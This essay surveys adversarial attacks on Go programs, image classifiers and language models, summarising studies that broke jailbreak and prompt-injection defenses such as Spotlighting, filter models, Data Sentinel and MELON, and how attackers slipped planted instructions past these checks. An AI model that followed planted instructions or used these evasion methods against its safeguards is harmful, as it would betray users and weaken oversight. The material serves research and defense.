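Two events in 2026 show how large the gap remains between a Go program's ordinary strength and its robustness. In July the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, Shin had planned to avoid fights and take solid territory, and he won the last game by 11.5 points. Observers had thought even one win would be a success. In August Ke Jie, a Chinese champion who lost to the program AlphaGo in 2017, claimed on a livestream that people can beat the strongest programs by playing like an idiot, even after giving the program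 a nine-stone head start. He was not reporting a test, but his claim, which appears in 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), matches what Pelrine did in 2023.

### What a software patch fixes

A programmer can fix a missing length check with one line that rejects every input that is too long, without knowing which inputs attackers have tried.

The rule against early passing worked the same way. No one could write a similar rule for rings, because KataGo has no line of code that judges whether a ring is safe. The judgment comes from millions of weights, which the network also uses for every other position. Retraining adjusts the weights until the network gets the practice positions right, but that doesn't guarantee it will get other positions right.

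Wu explained in the online discussion of *Beyond the Board* why that hope failed. Rings can differ in size, in whether they enclose secure space of their own, in how solidly their stones connect, in whether the group inside is alive, and in how many empty points each group has left. Only ten such features with two possible values each would give 1,024 kinds of ring. Ordinary fights between groups vary just as much, but the network learns them well because they come up constantly in self-play. Rings are rare in self-play, and what the network knows about ordinary fights does not carry over to them well enough. An adversary needs to find only one kind of ring that the network gets wrong.

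However, the fault is concentrated in some parts of the network. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal signals on two boards that differed by a single stone, one with a ring and one without. The signals were similar up to the 25th layer but clearly different in a few channels of the 26th. Wu's retraining had changed the same channels. Understanding these channels better might someday allow a more precise repair than retraining.

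A programmer also has a specification, an exact statement of what the program must and must not do. With a specification, engineers can sometimes go beyond patching and prove that a whole class of flaws is absent. For example, they can prove that a program will never write past the end of its allotted memory on any input up to a set size. Such proofs have traditionally taken a long time, and experts spent about 20 person-years verifying one operating system kernel, seL4.

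A proof covers only the stated property, and in some cases only inputs up to a stated size, but within those limits no attacker can violate the property. Go has a specification too, since the rules determine who wins any position under perfect play, but nobody can compute the answer for a full board because the game has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. For a language model, a program that generates text in response to a user's input, there is no exact specification of a harmful request, since a question about how criminals break a bank's encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief.

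### Features that are useful but fragile

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offered an explanation of why image classifiers are so hard to repair. They argued that classifiers pick up patterns that really do help to identify objects but that tiny changes can reverse. Let $f(x)$ be some number that a network could compute from a picture $x$, and let $y$ be +1 if the picture shows a cat and −1 if it shows a dog. The feature $f$ is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

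$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0$$

It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst change $\delta$ that the budget allows:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

Suppose the outline of the animal gives an average of 1 for $y\,f(x)$ and the attacker can lower it by 0.2. The worst case is 0.8, so the outline is robustly useful. A faint texture might give an average of only 0.1, which the attacker can lower by 0.5. Its worst case is −0.4, so under attack the texture points to the wrong animal. A network trained only for accuracy will use both features.

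To show that such fragile features exist, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each CIFAR-10 training picture until an ordinary network gave it a randomly chosen label, then relabeled the picture to match. To a person, the results looked like ordinary pictures with mostly wrong labels, such as a dog marked "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures labeled about 63% of normal pictures correctly, compared with 95% for a normally trained network and 10% for guessing. Only the small alterations linked the training pictures to their labels, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real cats and dogs.

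If this is right, adversarial examples exploit fragile patterns that help the network classify images. Removing those patterns would make the classifier less accurate, which vendors don't normally expect from a security patch. The explanation doesn't cover every case, though. In a 2019 reply, Preetum Nakkiran made adversarial examples without such patterns, and a network trained on them in the same way learned nothing useful about real pictures.

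It also applies only loosely to KataGo, which would gain strength by learning about rings. The gift attack is a closer match. Wu pointed out that the superko rule makes no difference in well over 99.9% of positions, and that the shape involved is usually harmless in real games. The network's predictions for that shape hardly change when the rule changes. KataGo appears to have learned that the shape is safe, which is nearly always true, and the adversary found a case where it isn't.

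### Flaws in software and flaws in models

Security specialists had begun to expect this kind of problem before anyone attacked KataGo. In *Securing AI*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) asked how the practices for reporting software flaws should change for machine learning. They described four differences.

The main argument was that fixes for models are partial and expensive. In one competition to make image classifiers robust, the winning entry trained on more than a billion extra images, and its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%. Attackers could still fool it more than half the time. Many models will therefore stay in use with flaws that their makers know about. OpenAI noticed a bug affecting its language model GPT-3 and decided that retraining the model wasn't worth an estimated $4.6 million. A fix can also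 create another weakness. For example, training a detector to find hidden tanks may make it easier to trick into reporting tanks that aren't there.

Lohn and Hoffman also expected flaws to vary from user to user, because many models adapt to one person's voice or face. A single patch might therefore not suit every user. Finally, they considered published attacks on models less useful to real attackers than published attacks on software. For example, a pattern painted on a missile launcher to hide it fails if a camera recognizes the launcher in just one frame.

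The first two points describe KataGo well, but the last two do not, because the cyclic attack worked on programs that different groups had trained separately, and a person could carry it out by hand.

Lohn and Hoffman acknowledged that software patching does not always work. The fixes for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors, came slowly and made computers slower. The WannaCry attack of 2017 hit Britain's National Health Service hard because it still used Windows XP, an old system for which no patch was available. The problem in these cases was mostly that patches came late or did not reach everyone. A sound patch closes the hole once it is installed. KataGo, by contrast, received its new training promptly and still lost to the next ring attack.

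### A proof about guardrails

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025, published in a journal in May 2026), Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), set out to prove that no one can fix a language model's guardrails once and for all. Guardrails are the rules and filters that stop a model from answering forbidden requests, and an input that gets past them is called a jailbreak. The argument adapts Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem.

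The proof uses a hypothetical checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it receives a valid proof of it. The proof applies this checker to statements of the form "every program that prints the prompt $x$ is longer than $n$ bits", where $x$ is a prompt the guardrails forbid.

1. There are only finitely many programs of $n$ bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. The guardrails forbid infinitely many prompts, so the statement is true for infinitely many of them.
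2. Suppose the checker could accept a proof of the statement for some prompt. Then someone could write a program that tries all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, shortest first, until the checker accepts one, and then prints that prompt.
3. This program consists of a fixed piece of code plus the number $n$, which takes up about $\log_2 n$ bits. If the fixed code has 10,000 bits and $n$ is a million, the whole program has about 10,020 bits.
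4. The program has now printed a prompt that, according to the accepted proof, no program of up to a million bits can print. That is a contradiction, so the checker can never accept such a proof.

Vassilev's conclusion that some harmful prompts will evade any set of guardrails does not follow from these steps. The statement that nobody can prove is about the length of the shortest program that prints a prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without knowing this length. The theorem also applies to a filter that blocks everything, yet no harmful prompt gets through that filter. Such a filter is useless, and every useful one may well have holes, but this proof does not establish that.

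Even if the conclusion is right, it shows only that a successful prompt exists. Vassilev acknowledged that the proof does not give attackers a way to find one. KataGo does not play Go perfectly, so it was already clear, without a proof, that some way to beat it existed. Wang and colleagues discovered that an attacker could find one with a fraction of the compute used to train KataGo.

In its June 2026 announcement, NIST advised developers to search constantly for new jailbreaks, update the guardrails when they find one, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. This advice does not depend on the theorem. Vassilev said the goal is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have.

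In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI published estimates of what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading language models reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the most expensive model to jailbreak would cost an attacker more than a hundred times as much as the least expensive. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, one that works across many requests, for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. All four models presumably have holes, so a theorem proving only that holes exist would apply equally to all of them.

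By the same standard, retraining helped KataGo somewhat. The original adversary won 97% of games at 4,096 visits after 2,223 processor-days of training. The adversary that Tseng and colleagues trained separately against the final version from the nine rounds stopped improving after 1,401 processor-days, when it won 4% of games at the same number of visits. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as retraining KataGo. Tseng and colleagues proposed finding ways to generate attacks with less computing, so that a defender could train on many more of them, and methods that let a program learn more from each attack. They also suggested dropping the assumption that the program stays fixed while the attacker studies it, since a defender who updates the program during the attack forces the attacker to keep starting over.

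### Known holes left open

A model's defenses can fail and still be repairable. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes defending KataGo against any fixed attack as "quick and easy". A developer who learns of a particular jailbreak can at least try to train the model against it, though some apparently do not.

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a FAR.AI report from May 2026, describes tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Pelrine is the Go player who beat KataGo by hand. The model refused every harmful request that the testers made directly. When they used three kinds of jailbreak, none of which needed much skill, between 98% and 100% of the attempts succeeded. Someone had posted one of the three on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on the new model without any changes.

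DeepSeek could have caught the problem without an adaptive attack, by running a static evaluation with an attack that was already public. The result is therefore poor evidence that models cannot be patched, since any patch the company attempted failed against an attack it should have covered. It does show a practical limit on patching that is unrelated to how models learn. DeepSeek releases its models' weights publicly, and it cannot update the copies people have already downloaded.

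## Twelve defenses for language models, 2025

By 2025 much of the research on attacking and defending models had moved from image classifiers to language models, where researchers study two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. A prompt injection comes from someone other than the user, who plants instructions in something the model will read on the user's behalf, such as a web page or an email, and hopes the model will follow them. Prompt injection is most dangerous for agents, which are language models that can use tools to do things like send email or delete files.

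In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defenses against jailbreaks or prompt injections and got past all of them. Their attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker reaches the goal, was above 90% for most of the defenses. The papers introducing most of the twelve had reported rates near zero. The fourteen researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and elsewhere. Two of them, Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had attacked image defenses together in 2020. The team released the study in October 2025, and USENIX Security accepted it for 2026.

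### Old attacks and small budgets

Nasr and colleagues judged the testing of language-model defenses "strictly worse" than the testing of image defenses had been a decade earlier, for two reasons. Many defenders ran a fixed list of jailbreaks or injections from earlier papers, which had worked on older models when first published. Others ran a general-purpose automated attack without adapting it to the defense, and gave it little computing time.

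Testing against a fixed list of attacks can make any defense look good if the underlying model already resists those attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested a standard fixed injection on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defense, and it worked 0.3% of the time, so any defense added to that model would also have shown an attack success rate near zero.

The lapse came partly from the earlier success of automated attacks on image classifiers. In ordinary computer security, people find the best attacks and use software as an aid. Image classifiers were an exception, because programs such as projected gradient descent needed little computation and fooled them far more reliably than any person could. Researchers who turned to language models expected programs to do as well there.

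Attacks on text are harder to search for than attacks on images because an attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but has to replace a word with another, and even a small replacement may change the model's answer unpredictably. GCG, a well-known gradient-based attack on language models, makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to find one string of 20 word fragments. A defender who lacks the computing power for this will be tempted to test against a fixed list of attack strings or to stop the attack early.

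### How the researchers attacked

Nasr and colleagues used four existing kinds of attack: gradient-based attacks, reinforcement learning (in which a language model learns from its successes and failures to write better attacks), automated search and human attackers. For each defense, they picked the kind they expected to work best. All four kinds involve repeatedly testing a text on the defended system and revising it based on the system's reaction. In the search attack, which they used most, another language model suggests the revisions, with up to 800 tries per test case.

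They put no tight limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defense worked, however much computation an attack took. A good cipher also relies on the computation needed to break it, but no existing computer can do that much. In their view, a defense that a cluster of processors can beat in 24 hours does not offer comparable protection. Their success rates are therefore a poor measure of how much a defense raises the price of an attack, which FAR.AI has tried to estimate for jailbreaks.

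Nasr and colleagues tested most of the injection defenses on AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces. An agent carries out a task for a user, such as listing who will attend a meeting, and encounters planted text meant to make it do something else. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the planted task. AgentDojo supplies only fixed attacks, so they ran their own attacks on 80 of its cases.

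### Extra instructions

Three of the twelve defenses change only the text the model receives. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) proposes putting delimiters around outside text, marking it or encoding it to help the model tell where it came from. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. RPO, a defense against jailbreaks, adds a protective instruction that a program has tuned against known attacks.

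The fixed attacks in AgentDojo succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting, but the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both Spotlighting and sandwiching. Against RPO, a reinforcement learning attack succeeded 98% of the time and a gradient attack 96%.

The 1% success rate for fixed attacks is due more to the model than to Spotlighting. It comes from a test on MetaSecAlign, which its developers had already trained to resist injections. Without Spotlighting, 5% of fixed attacks and 96% of search attacks worked on that model, and with it, 1% and 99% did. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no such training, Spotlighting reduced the success rate of fixed attacks only from 30% to 28%. A defender who tried it on several models would have noticed the weakness even without an adaptive attack.

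### Training on known attacks

Three more defenses train the model on examples of attacks. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) took ordinary requests that come with material to work on, inserted an unrelated instruction into the material, and trained the model to prefer answering the user's request over the inserted instruction. One coauthor was David Wagner, who had broken ten detectors of adversarial images with Carlini in 2017.

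This training reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks on a 70-billion-parameter model from 14.7% to 1.9%. Chen and colleagues also tested their models against GCG, which they called an adaptive attack, and described their work as a first step. GCG optimizes its text against the particular model, but it was not designed to get around this kind of training. The search attack that Nasr and colleagues ran succeeded 96% of the time.

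Later, *PISmith* (2026) compared attacks on a smaller version of the same model across 13 benchmarks. Three existing search methods succeeded on average 11%, 16% and 21% of the time. An attacker model trained by reinforcement learning on only 100 examples from one of the benchmarks succeeded 87% of the time on its first try and almost always within ten tries. A defender who tested against only the three search methods would have reported a fairly strong defense.

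In every case tested, reinforcement learning attacks succeeded against the other two defenses in this family: StruQ, an injection defense, and Circuit Breakers, a jailbreak defense.

Nasr and colleagues recognized the problem from image classifiers, where adversarial training had worked when the defender searched for strong new attacks during training but failed when it relied on weak attacks prepared beforehand. The language-model defenses had been trained mostly on prepared attacks. Using stronger attacks during training might help, but Nasr and colleagues expected this to protect only against the kinds of attack used. KataGo kept losing to new rings after nine rounds of such training.

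### Filter models

Four of the defenses leave the model unchanged and add a filter, a separate classifier that reads the model's inputs or outputs and blocks text that looks dangerous. Three of them, Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard, are small language models trained on a mixture of harmless texts and known attacks. Google has not published how the fourth, Model Armor, works.

The researchers let the search attack see each filter's verdict and confidence score. With Gemini 2.5 Pro behind the filter, the attack succeeded at least 90% of the time against three of the filters and 71% of the time against PIGuard. A filter is itself a neural network that can be fooled, as Carlini and Wagner had found with the detectors of 2017. Combining several filters did not stop the attacks.

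Many of the texts that got past the filters looked like ordinary office messages and made no obvious attempt to override the user. A filter strict enough to catch them would also block many harmless messages. Nasr and colleagues still considered filters useful because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers.

### Hidden checks

The last two defenses rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Data Sentinel gives a separate model a secret key and asks it to repeat the key while ignoring the text under inspection. If instructions in the text take over the model, it doesn't repeat the key, and the system flags the text. Its inventors reported that Data Sentinel missed almost no attacks, including some they had adapted to it.

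Reinforcement learning bypassed the defense in every case. The attacker made the protected model do a task the user hadn't set, with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as on an undefended model. Keeping the key secret didn't help, because the attacker doesn't need to know it. The planted text only has to leave the model able to repeat the key.

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, designed a more elaborate check:

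1. The agent works on the user's task, and MELON examines each tool call before the agent carries it out.
2. In parallel, MELON gives the same model the material the agent has retrieved, but replaces the user's request with a neutral one, such as a request for a summary.
3. If a tool call in the real run closely resembles one from the neutral run, MELON stops the agent.

MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with only the task of summarizing a document. That task gives the agent no reason to send an email, so if it tries to send the same email in both runs, the instruction probably came from the document. Zhu and colleagues tested MELON with four fixed types of attack on all 629 attack cases in AgentDojo. On GPT-4o, the attacks' average success rate fell from 16.06% to 0.24%. The second run doubles the number of model calls, and the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell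 from 80% to 68%.

They also offered a mathematical guarantee for a version that uses $n$ different neutral requests and averages the resulting similarity scores. It flags an attack if the average exceeds a threshold $\theta$. If an attack's expected score is $\mu_V$, the probability of missing it is at most

$$\exp\big(-2n(\mu_V-\theta)^2\big), \quad \text{provided that } \mu_V>\theta$$

With an expected score of 0.7, a threshold of 0.5 and 100 requests, the bound is $e^{-8}$, or about 0.03%. The condition on the right excludes the attacks that matter most, because an adaptive attacker looks for text that produces different tool calls in the two runs, which lowers the expected score. If the expected score falls to 0.3, the guarantee no longer applies, and more requests make a miss more likely.

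### What knowledge of a defense is worth

Nasr and colleagues tested MELON against an attacker who knew the defense and one who did not. On the open model Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without any description of MELON. By trial and error, it found texts that triggered the harmful tool call in the real run but not in the neutral one. When the researchers gave the attacker full knowledge of MELON's paper and code, the success rate rose to 95%.

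The secret therefore protected the defender in about one case in five. The neutral request passes one of the tests for a good secret because it is easy to replace. Zhu and colleagues tried four other requests, which worked about as well. But replacing it often would do little against an attacker who succeeds three times out of four without knowing the request.

MELON was weaker in this test than in the original one, even against fixed attacks. On Llama 3.3 70B, 23% of these attacks succeeded, but Zhu and colleagues had reported less than 1% for the same kind of attack. The difference in set-up may account for part of the 95%. It doesn't explain the result on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where no fixed attack got past MELON but 89% of the search attacks did.

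*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) had reported a larger effect some months earlier. Its attacks bypassed all eight prompt injection defenses tested, including detectors, added instructions and extra training, each with a success rate above 50%. The attackers had white-box access to the agent and the defense. The agents ran on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B, and faced 100 test cases.

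Two of the eight defenses target the garbled strings that gradient-based attacks tend to produce. One blocks text that a language model finds very improbable, and the other rewords outside text before the agent reads it. Zhan and colleagues compared strings optimized for an undefended agent with strings optimized for the defended one:

| Defense | Agent | Attack made without the defense in mind | Attack made for the defense |
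|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking improbable text | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Blocking improbable text | Llama 3 8B | 22% | 61% |
| Rewording | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Rewording | Llama 3 8B | 8% | 54% |

A trained detector caught 61% of plain prompt injections. When the attacker optimized the text to fool both the agent and the detector, the detector caught 1% on one agent and 10% on the other. Carlini and Wagner had taken a similar approach when they merged a classifier with its detector.

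Knowing the defense helped attackers more here than against MELON because the less informed attackers had different access to the defense in the two cases. Those in the table prepared their strings without ever interacting with the defense. The search attack on MELON was given no description of the defense, but it repeatedly tested its texts on the defended system, which revealed much of the same information. Keeping a defense's design secret protects little if attackers can query it hundreds of times.

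Zhan and colleagues attacked each defense separately and did not measure how much the defenses interfered with normal use. They suggested that combining the defenses might work better.

### The same defenses on two models

The next table gives Nasr and colleagues' AgentDojo results for the defenses that can be added to any model. The median number of tries covers only cases where the search succeeded.

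| Defense | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median tries, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |
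| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% |

On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the attacker needed about one more try with Spotlighting than without it. PIGuard was the strongest of the seven, but it roughly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. Nasr and colleagues doubted that PIGuard would stay as resistant if its developers tuned it to block fewer harmless texts.

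The choice of model made as much difference as most of the defenses. Even with no defense, no fixed attack worked on GPT-5 Mini, but the search succeeded 75% of the time. Nasr and colleagues expected a larger budget to break GPT-5 Mini too, but did not test this. The search ran only once per case, so small differences, such as 81% with Protect AI and 75% without it, are probably noise.

The researchers did not test defenses that restrict what an agent can do, because attacks on them would have been bound to fail in most of the chosen cases.

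### People against programs

Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In each of 40 challenges, contestants wrote text to plant in material an agent would read, watched what the agent did and tried again. Shorter successful texts earned more points, so contestants had a reason to keep looking for new solutions after their first success.

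The contestants did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defense, so they knew much less than Kerckhoffs's principle assumes. They still beat every challenge. Their successful attacks included 265 against Spotlighting, 178 against prompt sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

Each defended challenge had an undefended twin, but comparing their success rates per submission can mislead, because contestants varied in skill, put different amounts of effort into different challenges, and sometimes submitted many similar texts. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, 43.7% of submissions succeeded with Spotlighting and 28.8% without it, which is not good evidence that Spotlighting helps attackers. MELON lowered the rate on five of the six models in its challenge, in one case from 11.1% to 0.4%. It probably made a typical attempt less likely to work, although someone always succeeded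 eventually.

The researchers compared the contestants with the search attack on 29 combinations of model and defense. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69% within its 800 tries. The people also needed fewer tries overall. But this compares many people with a single run of a program whose results vary a lot from run to run. Of the three contestants who attempted all 29 combinations, the best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

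Nasr and colleagues concluded that companies should keep employing human attackers and tell them about every defense in the system. They advised academics who invent defenses to spend time trying to break them by hand, and to release code that makes it easy for others to try. In February 2026, however, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* an automated attack that beat a commercial filter. Human testers had fully beaten that filter only once in more than 3,700 hours.

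### What counts as success

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the change to the image stays within the perturbation budget and the classifier gives the wrong label, and a program can check both. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, argued that attacks on language models have no equally clear test of success.

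A jailbreak succeeds if the model gives a harmful answer, but nobody has a formal definition of harmful. Early studies searched the answer for certain phrases. Later ones asked another language model to judge it. These judges often count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, even if it is useless to a criminal, and attackers can fool them. People without expert knowledge also struggle to judge answers, such as whether instructions for a bomb would work.

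The judge can also accidentally make a defense look stronger than it is. Suppose an undefended model gives 100 harmful answers and the judge flags 80 of them. An output filter built from the same judge will block those 80. The judge misses the other 20, so the measured attack success rate is 0% although 20 harmful answers got through.

The perturbation budget has no natural counterpart either. A forbidden answer is forbidden whatever the user typed, so any text may count as an attack, even a trivial request to repeat harmful text the attacker supplied. Without a common limit on attacks, it is hard to compare defenses or prove anything about them.

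Rando and colleagues named two further obstacles. A defense can reach perfect safety by refusing every request, so a test must also measure how useful the model remains, and usefulness depends on what people want from it. Companies also update their models without notice, so later researchers may be unable to repeat a result.

Prompt injection is easier to measure than jailbreaking because, as Zhan and colleagues pointed out, an evaluator can check whether the agent used the tool the attacker wanted it to use. This makes the AgentDojo results more reliable than the jailbreak results in the twelve-defense study. But the reinforcement-learning attacker earned high scores against StruQ that were not evidence about the defense, so Nasr and colleagues checked all the attacks by hand.

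Rando and colleagues considered several objections. One was that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image errors, since the model only has to avoid certain answers in every context. They replied that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. Another was that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. They accepted that this may be true for typical attacks but saw little improvement against the strongest ones.

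For a 2026 conference they gave the paper a bleaker title, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. Its argument supports only the weaker claim that the field can't measure its progress reliably. They recommended working on smaller problems that can be defined exactly, as the perturbation budget had made possible for images, and said that research on real attacks is still worthwhile where the harm is obvious.

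### Fixed tests in 2026

Tests with fixed attacks continued to make defenses look stronger than they were after the twelve-defense study. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the strongest fixed attack with the strongest adaptive attack on each of several defenses. On the small open model Qwen3-4B, the fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the adaptive ones 41.8%. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, the defenses that had done best against fixed attacks.

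These success rates for adaptive attacks are lower than the ones Nasr and colleagues found for the same three defenses. The studies used different models and test cases, so they are not strictly comparable, but a different adaptive attack can also produce a much lower rate. A measured success rate of 50% is therefore a lower bound on what attackers can achieve, just as measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on a defense's true robustness.

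*RAISED* (2026), an October paper on a new injection defense, is more careful and claims robustness only against fixed attacks. The researchers also ran the PISmith attacker against their defense, but it received no feedback it could use to improve. They reported the run as a failure, did not count it as evidence of robustness, and left open whether the defense would stop an adaptive attacker.

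## Defenses that held, and objections to assuming the worst attacker

In the studies that attacked published defenses, only two defenses proved as robust as their inventors had claimed, and both were forms of adversarial training. Defenses with a mathematical proof and defenses that limit what a hijacked agent can do have also held up so far, although those studies mostly left them out. All of these defenses reduce ordinary performance, and all protect against less than a user might hope.

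### Attacking the network while it learns

Ordinary training looks for the weights $\theta$ that make a network's average loss as small as possible. Adversarial training looks for the weights that make the worst-case loss small:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the attacker's change to the picture $x$. Researchers call this a min-max problem, because the defender minimizes what the attacker maximizes. The inner part is the worst-case loss that evaluators try to measure in a finished network, and the defender approximates it as they do, with projected gradient descent. A typical recipe for CIFAR-10 runs as follows:

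1. Take a batch of training pictures.
2. Attack the current network with ten steps of projected gradient descent on each picture, moving each pixel by 2 levels per step and never more than 8 levels from its original value.
3. Adjust the weights so that the network does better on the altered pictures, with their correct labels.
4. Repeat with the next batch, attacking the network as it now stands.

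The fourth step is the main difference from the training that failed elsewhere. KataGo trained against one frozen adversary at a time, and developers of language-model defenses trained them mostly on attacks prepared in advance. In this method, the network trains on a new attack for every picture, made for its current weights. Image attacks take little enough computation to allow this, though each round of training still takes about nine times as much computation as it would without them. The method also leaves the gradient usable, so an evaluator who follows it and finds no successful attack has some evidence that the network is robust.

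In the 2018 study of conference defenses, Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs a standard set of attacks on published networks, now lists it at 44.04%, so years of better attacks have lowered its accuracy by about three points. The current leader, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), keeps 73.71%. An October 2026 survey, *Lipschitz Thinking*, still gives this as the best result.

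MeanSparse, a rival entry, repeats an old mistake on a small scale. It adds an operation to the leading network after training, which raises the network's accuracy under the standard attacks to 75.28%. An attack that uses the backward-pass approximation lowers this to 73.10%, below the network's accuracy without the addition. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still described the MeanSparse network as the most robust, at 75.28%.

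Bartoldson and colleagues trained the leading network on 300 million computer-generated images. They also trained many smaller networks and fitted curves to the results to predict how accuracy under attack would rise with more computing. The curves level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips available in 2024.

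They then showed people some of the altered pictures that fool their best network, and estimated that people would also score about 90%. In roughly one picture in ten, the attack had changed the image so much that the original label no longer fitted. Attacks on robust networks tend to produce such pictures, because the attacker has to change something that matters to the label. The usual scoring is wrong for these pictures, since it expects the original label and a network that gives a different one may be right.

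Robust networks also make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. Bunzel compared 186 of them with undefended networks. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks correctly classify 93.65% of unaltered pictures on average, while the best undefended network classifies 99.50% correctly, so the robust networks make about a dozen times as many errors. Part of the gap comes from differences in design. Across all 98 robust networks tested at that budget, the average gap is 12 points against the best undefended network but 7.6 points against undefended networks of the same or a similar design. A network trained against small changes to every pixel also gains only limited resistance to other kinds of change.

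### Proofs within a radius

A certified defense comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed, however much the attacker knows. Early proofs worked only for small networks. Randomized smoothing works with a network of any size, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a tight guarantee for it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

The system makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, classifies all the copies and answers with the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the answer stays the same for every change whose $\ell_2$ distance is below

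$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5, and 90% of the copies get the label "cat" and 10% "dog". Then $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is −1.28, so $R$ is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64.

The reason is that a small shift barely moves the cloud of noisy copies. If the attacker moves the picture a distance $d$, most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. The worst classifier for the defender is one with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move, and even then the share of copies labeled "cat" is

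$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{d}{\sigma}\Big)$$

In the example this is still 75% at a distance of 0.3 and falls to 50% at 0.64, where "cat" loses its majority. Any other classifier that starts with 90% does at least as well. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from the two probabilities alone.

The attacker may know the network, its weights and the value of $\sigma$. Only the noise sample is secret, and the system draws a new one for every query, so it passes both tests for a secret worth keeping.

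The guarantee covers only small changes. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, an attacker limited to a distance of 0.64 can change a single color value by 163 levels out of 255, or all 3,072 color values in a CIFAR-10 picture by about 3 levels each. The usual CIFAR-10 budget allows changes of up to 8 levels to every value, which can add up to a distance of 1.74, far outside the radius.

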